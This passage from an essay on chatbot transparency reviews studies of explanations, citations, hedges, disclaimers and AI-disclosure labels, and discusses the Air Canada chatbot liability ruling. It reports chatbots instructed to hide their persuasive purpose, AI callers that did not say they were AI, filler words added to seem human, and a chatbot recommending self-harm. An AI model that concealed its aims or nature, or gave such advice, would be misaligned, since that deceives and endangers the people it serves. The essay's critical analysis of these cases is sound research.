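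But a mistake about Brazil lowers the average as much as a mistake about somebody's kidneys. When the chatbot is wrong, which is rare, users with both an explanation and sources are less likely to notice than users with sources alone. For medical advice, it may be worth showing only sources and accepting a slightly lower average to catch more of the dangerous errors. People would probably also behave differently with a chatbot they had learned to rely on, and they might not be more careful.

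Contradictions in the explanations did help participants. Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil began with "yes" but then gave Brazil 213 million of the continent's roughly 430 million people, which is just under half. Participants relied less on these answers than on wrong ones with a consistent explanation. No explanation for a right answer contradicted itself, so a contradiction was a reliable sign of error in this set. Three examples aren't many, and better models presumably contradict themselves less. Still, a developer could have software look for contradictions and point them out, since a tired reader may miss them.

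People want explanations. *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence* (Poulsen, Hickie and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops with 32 young people about Mia, a chatbot that the research team first designed for professionals in Australian youth mental health services. Participants liked seeing how Mia had interpreted their words and how it then reached a recommendation, with research evidence linked to each step. They felt that this let them decide for themselves whether Mia was right. Some worried that a frank prediction about their mental health could put people off seeking help, but most thought that withholding it would be worse.

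The workshops explored what young people wanted from Mia but didn't measure whether they caught its mistakes. Kim and colleagues' results suggest caution, because participants felt more confident with an explanation even when Theta was wrong. Of what the young people asked for, the experiment supports only the links to evidence. A display of the chatbot's "thought process" could make them feel in control while leaving out what actually influenced the answer.

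### Sources that few people open

Sources can help users catch a chatbot's error because someone else wrote them. If the chatbot tells the man that ibuprofen is safe with ramipril and links to a leaflet that warns against it, he has a good chance of noticing the error if he opens the leaflet. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 45 participants wrote that they had decided against Theta's answer when the linked sources contradicted it.

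Participants clicked on a source in only 22% to 28% of the cases where Theta offered any. Several wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. That is a poor reason to believe an answer, since a chatbot can attach links to anything.

Better design might get more people to look. In He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think*, 372 Americans used a chatbot with web search to write a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the US should allow clinical gene editing of human embryos, eggs or sperm. They had to exchange at least four messages with it and cite at least four sources. He and Liu randomly gave each person one of four displays:

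- a **collapsible list**, which stayed closed until the user clicked a button above the reply;
- **hover cards**, which appeared when the mouse pointed at a citation;
- a **footer** with every source laid out below the reply;
- a **sidebar**, where each source stood level with the sentence that cited it.

Participants moved the mouse over a source card 33 times on average with the sidebar and 26 times with the footer, but only about six times with the closed list or the hover cards. However, a mouse crosses cards more often when the screen is full of them. People spent the most time reading sources with the closed list, 69 seconds in total, compared with 52 for the sidebar, 41 for the footer and 23 for the hover cards. Perhaps people who choose to open a list are more inclined to read it. With every display, people clicked through to a source less than once per message, even though the task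 required them to cite four.

The display had no significant effect on how far participants trusted the chatbot or how transparent they found it. It did seem to affect the scores an AI system gave their essays for critical thinking. The sidebar was associated with lower scores when the chatbot cited few sources and higher scores when it cited many. Based on the rounded coefficients, the turning point was roughly 18 citations per conversation, and participants saw about 26 on average. So the sidebar may suit somebody comparing evidence on gene editing, but it would probably only distract the man with the sore knee, who needs one leaflet. The experiment by He and Liu didn't test whether any of the displays helped people notice a false statement.

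All of this assumes that the source supports the claim. Kim and colleagues chose their sources from real, relevant pages that seemed mostly accurate, which makes sources look slightly better than they would in ordinary use. They also cite less encouraging studies of earlier systems. Liu and colleagues found that AI search engines often gave inaccurate citations and made statements that their sources didn't support, and Alkaissi and McFarlane found that ChatGPT invented medical references. Those systems are now old, so a company that wants credit for its citations should publish a current check of those citations.

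An invented reference is easy to expose because its link goes nowhere. Even so, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reports that courts in several jurisdictions have penalised lawyers for filing documents with made-up citations. If some lawyers don't look up the cases they cite, a man with a sore knee may not read a leaflet that a chatbot cites. A real page that doesn't support the claim is harder to detect, because he has to read the page. The chatbot could make checking much easier by quoting the sentence about ibuprofen and linking to the place where it appears. Ordinary software could confirm that the sentence is there before he sees the reply.

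### Saying "I'm not sure"

A chatbot can also indicate how much to trust a particular answer. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), another experiment led by Kim, was an early test of this. In it, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from an AI search engine, which was wrong on half the questions.

| What participants saw | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
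|---|---|---|
| AI answers with no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half beginning "I'm not sure, but…" or similar | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI answers, half beginning "It's not clear, but…" or similar | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person hedge significantly improved people's results, but the impersonal one didn't. The researchers attached the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one, and the hedges can't have shown people which answers to doubt. Within the first-person group, people did about equally well on hedged answers (75.7%) and plain ones (73.6%). Most likely, their results improved because a few hedges made them warier of everything the system wrote.

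Random hedges make people warier in general, which helps when a system is wrong half the time. With a system that is right 95% of the time, they would mostly make people doubt good answers. The last row of the table shows that people without the AI did at least as well as any group that had it, and were faster than the group with unhedged answers. They searched the web for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% for the group with unhedged answers.

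People also reported their own checking inaccurately. In the group without hedges, participants said they relied on their own reading of the linked sources for about three quarters of the questions, but the estimated share of questions on which they clicked a link was under 3%. The click estimate is imprecise because participants varied so much, but the gap is large enough to make surveys about checking look unreliable.

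A hedge would be far more useful if it appeared when the model was likely to be wrong. Kadavath and colleagues found that models can to some extent predict whether they will answer a question correctly, which gives developers some basis for deciding when to hedge. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which matching the wording of explanations to the model's measured confidence narrowed the gap between how sure users were and how often the model was right.

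Small differences in how an answer is worded can have large effects on how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 88% with "I'm sure it's". The figures shown are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be chance, but the difference between 4% and 88% is not. A developer who trains a model to sound brisk and helpful therefore also affects how many people believe it.

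Microsoft offers designers both "I'm not sure, but it seems…" and "I am 60% confident that…" as example phrases, but warns that such measures can backfire and need testing with their intended users. A company can check the second phrase because it specifies how often the chatbot should be right, which "I'm not sure" does not. If the company collects a thousand answers in which its chatbot claimed 60% confidence, about 600 should be right.

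### The disappearing disclaimer

The general warning is the easiest of the four to give, but one form of it, the medical disclaimer, has become rare in chatbots' answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models from several developers on 500 medical questions taken from common internet searches, asking each question three times. The researchers counted a disclaimer only if the model stated that it wasn't a medical professional or wasn't qualified to give medical advice, so "Ask your doctor" didn't count.

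By this definition, 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model contained a disclaimer. The average fell to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for those from 2024 and 0.97% for those from 2025. Answers from GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 contained none.

The trend is probably real, but the 2022 baseline is weak because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model included disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of its answers about drug safety and interactions. The man with the ramipril would therefore hardly ever have seen one, even when disclaimers were most common.

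Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall in disclaimers for medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 average doesn't fit their own results, because Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models they list for that year, gave a disclaimer on at least 26% of images of every type. That alone would put the average above 6%.

More recently, Flathers and colleagues found that disclaimers haven't vanished everywhere. Of the 35,055 chatbot replies about mental health in their study, 11% stated that the chatbot was an AI, wasn't a doctor or wasn't qualified to give medical advice. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus did this in 91% of its replies, while 21 of the 41 models did so in fewer than 2%. Newer models from the same company sometimes gave more disclaimers than older ones and sometimes fewer. Since Qwen 3.8 Max, a later Alibaba model, almost never gave one, the practice seems to be only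 a by-product of how each model turned out.

Most models now refer people to a professional instead. Software classified 85% of the replies as recommending this, and 95% when the writer was a patient or a relative. Human coders were stricter and found such advice in 74% of a sample where the software found it in 85%. A referral is more useful than a disclaimer because it gives the man something to do, and he already knew that the chatbot wasn't a doctor. But because nearly every reply includes this advice, he can't tell from it whether his own question is urgent.

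### Do people heed warnings?

Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, but developers should ask whether disclaimers work before restoring them all. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of how people deal with AI answers that may be wrong, and found the weakest and most mixed results for general warnings. In one study, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another, drawing attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by the particular false claims they read.

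There is only thin evidence for the claim, sometimes made, that a warning can increase trust by making a chatbot seem honest. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people rated short texts that had a disclaimer at the top, a disclaimer at the end or none. The position made no significant difference. At least one participant wrote that the disclaimer increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limits, but a remark like this is not a measured effect. The rating scale also looks doubtful, because people who had seen no disclaimer rated its influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, close to the 3.26 given by those who had seen one in a banner.

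A general warning has a more basic fault that better wording wouldn't fix. It stays the same for every answer, while calibrated trust has to vary from one answer to the next. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot's first answer was right and worse when it was wrong. A warning that lowers everyone's trust by the same amount should therefore help users when the answer is wrong and harm them when it is right.

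### Telling users where the chatbot fails

The most promising warnings in Blanchard and colleagues' review describe the specific situations in which an AI system tends to fail. Cabrera and colleagues found that such descriptions helped people spot a system's errors in three different kinds of task. This is only one study, and Blanchard and colleagues call the evidence limited. But the reasoning is sound, because the descriptions direct people to the answers that need checking and let them use the rest without delay.

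A health chatbot's warning might read, "This chatbot often misses interactions when someone takes several medicines. If you take more than three, ask a pharmacist." To write that truthfully, the company has to test the chatbot on people who take several medicines and publicly admit the weakness. A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" requires neither, which may be why so many companies use it.

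A chatbot's good answers don't guarantee that its users will make good decisions. Blanchard and colleagues report that members of the public who used leading models to identify a medical condition and decide what to do about it did worse than the models alone. These users also did no better than people who used their usual methods. A developer who tests only the model will miss this problem.

To apply these findings, the company behind the man's chatbot would keep the reason short and put the sentence from the ramipril leaflet directly under it, with a link. The chatbot would hedge only on whether a single tablet matters, which is the part in doubt, and only after the company had checked that its answers are wrong more often when it hedges this way. The chatbot should also ask whether he has kidney disease or takes a diuretic, since the danger to the kidneys is greater for some people. The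 general warning can stay at the bottom of the screen, as long as the company doesn't count it as a safeguard.

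## What disclosure does to trust and behaviour

A company that publishes its chatbot's weaknesses may hope that users will trust it more for being honest. Users could also trust it less, and whether that is bad depends on how much trust the chatbot deserved.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects the other party to mean well or behave well. A chatbot and the companies behind it are trustworthy if they deserve that trust. People can trust them even when they don't deserve it, since, as Krook points out, a conman depends on trust as much as a therapist does.

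Calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable the system is. If Léa is always right about interest rates but often wrong about tax, a customer with calibrated trust relies on Léa for rates and asks someone else about tax.

Gulati and Oliver think disclosure may reduce users' trust in chatbots, although the usual case for disclosure includes the claim that openness earns trust. Factory workers learn what a machine can do through training and repeated checks, but chatbot users, they argue, mostly go by how fluent and friendly the replies are, how quickly and consistently they arrive, and how much effort they save. These qualities don't show that an answer is right. If a company met the seven requirements of the EU's expert group, users would learn that the model produces likely text, reuses huge amounts of personal and public data, and makes mistakes at a known rate, and they would lose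 some of their trust.

The paper argues its case without reporting an experiment. It is also a weaker objection to openness than it first seems, because if users trust a chatbot only while they don't know its error rate, the chatbot never deserved that trust. Losing it might reasonably worry a company but shouldn't worry a regulator.

Krook fears the opposite, that an AI label could deepen trust. He compares it to a magic show, where people know the tricks aren't real and fall for them anyway. This comparison supports only a weaker claim, that knowing the truth doesn't stop people from being taken in. Krook's main evidence is a study funded by Meta, in which users trusted an application more when labels and notifications told them it ran on AI. The older research Krook cites is mixed. In some experiments people distrusted advice once they knew an algorithm had produced it, and in others they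 preferred it to human advice. In one experiment, radiologists thought less of advice from AI, while physicians with less expertise did not.

### Sales calls, a game and truck drivers

The best-known experiment, *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), was run when few people expected a machine on the phone to sound human. The marketing professor Xueming Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a tightly structured sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbots did not disclose that they were chatbots, they sold as much as proficient workers and about four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure before the conversation cut their sales by 79.7%, to slightly below those of the inexperienced workers, although the chatbots were just as competent.

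Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, and they thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The effect was weaker among customers who had some experience with AI and when the chatbot identified itself late in the call. Late disclosure works by letting customers make up their minds before they know they are talking to a machine. It is tempting for companies, but it would now be illegal in the EU.

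Luo concluded in an announcement by his employer, the Fox School of Business (2020), that disclosed chatbots "are not going anywhere currently". This was a fair reading of the data but a poor forecast, since more than a billion people a week now choose to talk to ChatGPT.

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), looked for the same prejudice without any conversation. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a human or a bot. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers told about half of the participants truthfully whether their partner was a human or a bot, and told the rest the opposite.

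Participants cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans. The bots' algorithm was good at the game because it rewarded cooperation, tentatively forgave lapses and punished long runs of defection. But when participants believed their partner was a bot, they cooperated about ten percentage points less, which eliminated the algorithm's advantage.

The gap wasn't significant in the first round but appeared in the second, even when the partner had just cooperated, and it persisted over 50 rounds. Telling another 190 people that they would do better if they treated the bot as a human didn't help either. Players who cooperated more also tended to earn more, so the prejudice probably cost them money.

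A later field experiment, reported in Xu, Dai and Yan's *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (2026), found a much smaller effect than Luo's. A voice chatbot phoned 11,000 drivers for YunYou Freight, a large Chinese truck-sharing platform. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond if the chatbot identified itself at the start. Interjections and filler words like "um" made them 5.6% more likely to respond and lengthened conversations by 24.9%. Outcomes improved even when the chatbot also identified itself. The article appeared in January 2026, but its manuscript number dates from 2022, so the calls probably predate the current generation of voice models.

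### Labels on arguments

People reading an argument seem to care very little whether a machine wrote it. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write messages in favour of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Each of 1,601 Americans read one message, which the researchers attributed to an expert AI model, to a human policy expert or to nobody.

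Support for the policy rose by 9.74 points out of 100 on average. The AI label changed this increase by 0.11 points compared with no label, and the margin of error allows a true difference of at most about two points either way. The label also made little difference to how accurate people thought the message was or how willing they were to share it. Older participants reacted about three points worse to the AI label than to the human one, although the abstract lists age among the characteristics that made no difference. The word "expert" in the label may also have made the AI seem more credible, and a legal notice wouldn't include it.

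Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, repeated the test in live conversation. In the last week of July 2026, days before Article 50 took effect, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot about one of 60 policies. The chatbot argued for the policy on behalf of a campaign, with instructions to use facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, and only the notice differed.

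| Notice | Average rise in support, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| A card with an "AI-generated" label, and a banner throughout the chat | 13.1 |
| The same, with the chatbot's instructions quoted on the card | 6.3 |

The label alone made no practical difference to persuasion, how warmly people felt about the chatbot or how manipulative they found it. People noticed the label, since 97.8% of those who saw it recalled it afterwards. But it told them nothing new, because at least 98% of people in every group knew they had been talking to AI. Almost 30% of those who saw no label remembered one anyway.

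People who read the instructions learned something new from them. They argued back more, felt more manipulated and thought less of the campaign's methods, though they didn't get significantly angrier. They also didn't leave early, and wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice.

This is encouraging for Léa's customer, because the information that helped is the kind she lacks. It also contrasts with the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which a warning and "Sponsored" labels had no significant effect on what people chose. Perhaps this is because a label marks a product but doesn't explain how it is being sold. However, the card in the British experiment also revealed an order to conceal the goal, which would make any company look bad. A bank that had to publish its instructions would stop giving that order, and a plain sentence about the new deposit might have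 a weaker effect. Some participants may also have reported a smaller change of mind because they didn't want to look fooled.

Less persuasion isn't always better. Neither experiment measured whether people ended up with more accurate beliefs. If a warning had halved the effect of the chatbot that argued people out of conspiracy theories, their beliefs would have ended up less accurate.

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) comes closer to testing calibration. In two experiments with 4,976 Americans and Britons, an "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. Like a general warning, the label reduced trust without matching it more closely to the headlines' accuracy.

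Suppose a customer follows 90% of a chatbot's advice, whether it is good or bad, and a label lowers this to 80%. If the advice is right nine times out of ten, she will decide correctly 74% of the time instead of 82%. Trusting all advice less helps only when the advice is wrong more than half the time. To tell which advice to reject, she needs something that differs between good and bad advice, as the sources did in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

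### Lower opinions, similar choices

Disclosure lowers people's opinions of AI's work more reliably than it reduces their use of it. In 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use consistently made people and organisations less trusted. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), disclosure made them seem less legitimate, whether or not participants already suspected that they had used AI. In its review of such studies, *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports that trust fell less among people who liked AI or thought it accurate.

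The participants were judging someone who admitted to using AI, much as a customer might judge a bank manager who said a chatbot wrote her letter of condolence. The result may not apply to a chatbot that identifies itself, because it isn't admitting to a shortcut. The same review describes a study in which readers trusted an AI-assisted text as much as any other but thought its author less qualified and less hard-working.

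Labels can also reduce trust in work that people and AI share. In the first study of *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people rated medical advice labelled "human", "AI" or "human + AI". They found the "AI" advice less empathic and less reliable than the "human" advice, by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. The "human + AI" advice did no better than the "AI" advice. A clinic whose doctors write advice with a machine's help might therefore lose as much trust by disclosing it as a clinic that leaves the whole job to the machine. Altay and Gilardi similarly found that readers of their headlines took "AI-generated" to mean that a machine had done everything. More specific wording might help the clinic, such as "Dr Martin wrote this and used AI to check the spelling".

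Ratings are also a poor guide to what people do. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a research survey, describes one experiment in which people thought a source was less competent after learning that it was AI, but were just as willing to use its advice. In another, people rated arguments with an AI label as less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues warn that such ratings don't necessarily show whether a message changes anyone's mind.

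*Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 327 studies with 281,954 respondents, found the same gap in how customers respond to robots, chatbots and algorithms. Customers tended to think less of the machines than of human staff, but chose them and bought from them about as readily. This suggests that customers' doubts often don't stop them from buying. The meta-analysis can't show how a notice affects customers, because it compares machines with people, not labelled machines with unlabelled ones.

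Emotional support is different, because the user's opinion of the reply is a large part of the benefit. In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, recipients felt less heard when they learned that a message came from AI, according to USC Marshall, the business school where the three worked. When AI and human replies were both truthfully labelled, the AI lost its advantage and people felt equally heard by each, as *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* recounts.

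*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes a related experiment in which AI wrote every reply and the replies were randomly labelled as human or AI. People found the "human" replies more empathetic, but less so the more they suspected that AI had edited them. A service like Koko would therefore probably seem less empathetic if it labelled its messages honestly, and also if it left recipients guessing whether AI had helped write them.

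### A declared machine as interviewer

The largest field test of a chatbot that identifies itself as an AI took place in job interviews. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied 70,884 applications for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. The recruitment firm randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer called Anna, or a choice between the two. At the start of each interview, Anna disclosed that it was an AI. Applicants knew that human recruiters made every hiring decision.

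Applicants assigned to Anna, the AI interviewer, got a job offer 9.73% of the time, compared with 8.70% for those assigned to a human. They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. They rated the interviews about the same, except that they found Anna less natural. Of those assigned to Anna, 3.30% reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of those interviewed by a human. When applicants could choose, 78% chose Anna. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the new workers were no less productive.

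Applicants were always told that Anna was an AI, however, so nobody knows how it would have done without disclosure. Disclosure may have put some applicants off, since 5% ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to AI, but some of them would presumably have noticed without being told.

The disclosure may even have helped with others, since Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job* reports that many candidates found the interview less intimidating. But someone who needs a job has a good reason to stay on the line, unlike someone who gets an unsolicited sales call.

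### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What people would have assumed without a notice | What they were deciding | Effect of learning that it was AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Machines vs. Humans* | Probably that a person was calling | Whether to buy | 79.7% fewer purchases |
| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | Not tested, since everybody was told something | Whether to risk being exploited | About 10 points less cooperation |
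| Xu and colleagues | Probably that a person was calling | Whether to respond | About 11% fewer responses |
| Gallegos and colleagues | 39% a person, 31% AI, the rest unsure | Whether an argument was convincing | None detected |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | That it was AI (98–99%) | The same, in conversation | None of practical size |

A notice can't do much if people already know what it tells them, which is how Rauchfleisch and Jungherr prefer to explain their result. That explanation doesn't fit the result of Gallegos and colleagues, whose AI label changed what most readers believed about the author. Of those who saw the label, 94.6% accepted it, but the message still persuaded them just as well.

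The task probably matters more. A reader can weigh an argument about student athletes without caring who wrote it, whereas a player in the prisoner's dilemma has to predict what the other side will do next. A customer on the phone has to decide whether the caller is worth her time, and she may feel less obliged to be polite to a machine. People on the phone can also hang up. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two rounds of conversation, and admit that in a real campaign people could ignore the chatbot altogether. (Hanging up can't be the whole story, because Luo's result held after allowing for it.)

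Luo's finding about customers with AI experience and the smaller drop among truck drivers both suggest that the penalty has faded since 2019, but the experiments differ in too many other respects to prove it. Repeating Luo's calls with a current voice model would be a better test. A European bank can no longer do this with its customers, because half of them would have to go without a notice, but it can still vary the notice's wording. Researchers at the University of Cologne registered a trial of this kind, *Justification for AI Use* (2025), to test whether people engage more with an AI caller that gives a reason for using AI.

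### Reminders for people who already know

Several American states require companion chatbots to remind users every few hours that the chatbot isn't human. None of the experiments described here tested recurring reminders, and their findings make the effect hard to predict.

Krook describes research on Replika, a companion app openly presented as an "AI friend". Users became attached to it if they felt it gave them support, encouragement and security. Some described it as artificial, others as a mirror or part of themselves. Some considered it a friend while knowing it wasn't human, so a reminder of that would give them no new information.

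The banner in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment worked like a permanent reminder, and it changed participants' warmth towards the chatbot by no more than about five points out of 100. But the participants had known the chatbot for only a few minutes, and it was talking about government policy.

If reminders did work on users of companion chatbots, they might work as the labels did in the empathy experiments, by making people feel less heard. That could help someone who has been neglecting his friends. For someone with nobody else to talk to, it could take away some comfort without replacing it, and repeated reminders that her only confidant is a machine might make her lonelier. This fear is reasonable but unproven, and there is some evidence against it. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* cites a study in which people benefited from talking about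 their feelings for 25 minutes, whether they believed they were talking to AI or to a person.

A company that runs companion chatbots could find out by randomly varying how often adult users see the reminder, following them for several months, and comparing their loneliness, hours of use and time spent with other people. It should also test different wordings. The British result suggests that people respond to facts they don't already know, so "I am an AI" may achieve less than "We designed this app to keep you talking, and you have been here for three hours."

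Some notices appear only when a conversation becomes unsafe. Krook reports that after a Belgian user died by suicide, the company behind the chatbot added a notice that directs people to support services. Journalists found that the chatbot could still recommend self-harm before the notice appeared.

### Why an honest company may need a law

In 2026 a radio presenter in Brisbane got a call about property from "Daniel", a real-estate assistant. It took her several minutes to realise that Daniel was an AI agent. She said Daniel did not initially disclose that it was an AI or that the call was being recorded, according to the ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026).

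The company that used Daniel may just have been careless, or it may have had a commercial reason. Suppose two banks compete for 200 savers, all of whom will open a deposit somewhere. Suppose also that a bank whose chatbot identifies itself loses 11% of its customers, the figure from the truck drivers, to a rival whose chatbot doesn't.

| | Rival keeps quiet | Rival discloses |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank keeps quiet** | Bank 100, rival 100 | Bank 111, rival 89 |
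| **Bank discloses** | Bank 89, rival 111 | Bank 100, rival 100 |

Each bank gets more customers by not disclosing its chatbot, whatever the other does. A manager who discloses voluntarily will have to explain the eleven lost customers every quarter, and sooner or later somebody will drop the notice. If a rule binds both banks, neither loses customers by disclosing, and savers know they are talking to a chatbot. A company can therefore sincerely support a law requiring disclosure even if it wouldn't disclose voluntarily.

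The argument is weaker if the savers who are put off keep their money at home instead of going to the rival. Then the two honest banks get 89 customers each, so they lose business under the rule and have a reason to lobby against it. They might also go back to human staff, which would suit the customers who wanted a person.

Competition might show customers which companies use chatbots without a law requiring disclosure, but only if someone punishes false claims to be human. A bank with human advisers has good reason to advertise them, and customers could then guess that a bank that doesn't mention any is using a machine. Without punishment for lying, a chatbot could easily claim to be human, and customers couldn't rely on the claim.

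If most people now recognise a chatbot anyway, a company loses little by giving the notice that Article 50(1) requires. It has a much stronger incentive to hide the chatbot's purpose. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, revealing the chatbot's instructions halved its effect and made people favour stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. Few companies would volunteer their instructions while their competitors kept quiet, and Article 50(1) doesn't require them to.

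Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, under which an advertisement must name its sponsor and, if it uses personal data to target people, explain how. They want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit, because a deployer could misdescribe its purpose.

### Could hiding the machine be good for users?

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest that some people might agree to be deceived, since bots in their experiment got better cooperation when they passed as human. A bot can't ask for permission at the time, because asking would reveal that it is a bot, so people would have to agree on a policy in advance. The researchers compare this to orchestra auditions held behind a screen, where the jury gives up some information so that its prejudices can't affect the result.

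But a jury can see the screen, and knows what it isn't being told and why. The bank could do the equivalent by announcing that either a person or a machine may answer and that it won't reveal which. That would be honest, but it would break EU law and probably wouldn't work. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes a "Replicant Effect", in which people trust AI-written content less in settings where they believe it is mixed with human-written content. Customers might become suspicious of the bank's human advisers too.

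It also matters who gains from the deception. In the prisoner's dilemma, the people who cooperated tended to earn more. In Luo's sales calls, the company gained the extra sales, but a purchase doesn't show that the customer was better off.

Comfort is a harder case, because people feel more heard when they believe a kind reply came from a human. But that benefit lasts only until they find out that an AI wrote it. Truthfully labelled AI replies did as well as truthfully labelled human ones, so a service can be honest about using AI and still help its users.

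The truck drivers' chatbot seems to get around the dilemma by identifying itself and then sounding human anyway. Drivers also told it more when it used filler words such as "um". Google's phone assistant Duplex used them too, and Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues remark that a machine wouldn't ordinarily hesitate except to make people think it was human. A company that adds such hesitations after a notice obeys the disclosure rule but works against its purpose. That hardly matters to a driver who wants a load and knows who is calling, but it matters more to a saver whose bank wants to sell her a deposit.

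Responding to the experiment in Nature Middle East (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt hoped for a right to know by default, at a minimum where an interaction could cause material or psychological harm. Such a right would allow games or experiments whose players have agreed that they may be misled, but it would cover savings advice and companion chatbots, where people can lose money or get hurt.

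## Who answers for what a chatbot says

Suppose the bank has told its customer everything she could want to know about its chatbot, Léa, including that it is a machine and makes mistakes. The customer asks whether she could withdraw her €5,000 early, and Léa replies that this would cost nothing. In March she loses her job and withdraws the money, and the bank keeps the interest and charges her €80. The accountability half of explicability requires somebody to answer for Léa's reply, and disclosure alone doesn't meet that requirement.

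Léa can't answer for what it says. CNPEN holds that a machine is not a moral agent and that users should never perceive a chatbot as a responsible person, "even by projection". The committee fears that if people started to blame chatbots, society could end up with uncontrollable agents that obey none of its norms. Léa also owns nothing, so it can't pay €80.

CNPEN would divide responsibility among its four parties, from user to manufacturer, case by case, depending on the technical details and each party's role. Users may bear some responsibility if they use a chatbot maliciously or inappropriately, while developers and manufacturers bear some "in all cases". This is reasonable as ethics, but a customer with an €80 complaint needs to know whom to write to before the four parties have worked out their shares.

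### An airline disowns its chatbot

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the website, which stated that the airline did not grant the discount after the trip.

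Moffatt paid full price for flights both ways and applied for the discount within a week. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. Moffatt took the dispute to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

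To win, Moffatt had to establish five things, which together make up negligent misrepresentation:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care. Rivers found that it did, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
2. The statement was untrue or misleading, as the airline's own page showed.
3. The airline had been negligent. It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement. Rivers saw no reason why a passenger should know that one part of a website was accurate and another wasn't.
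5. Relying on it caused a loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute at full fare.

Rivers awarded $650.88 in Canadian dollars, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

The ruling is a weak precedent. Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court decision. Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other private-law scholars, though he expected many similar cases. Barry Sookman's commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats it as a small step from earlier law on companies' liability for automated tools they had programmed in advance.

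The airline also defended itself badly, leaving undecided two arguments that a better-prepared company will try. It filed no information about how its chatbot worked, so Rivers never had to consider whether a reply that nobody wrote differs from one that a programmer wrote. It relied on its contract terms without producing them, so the ruling leaves open whether a clause could have protected it from liability.

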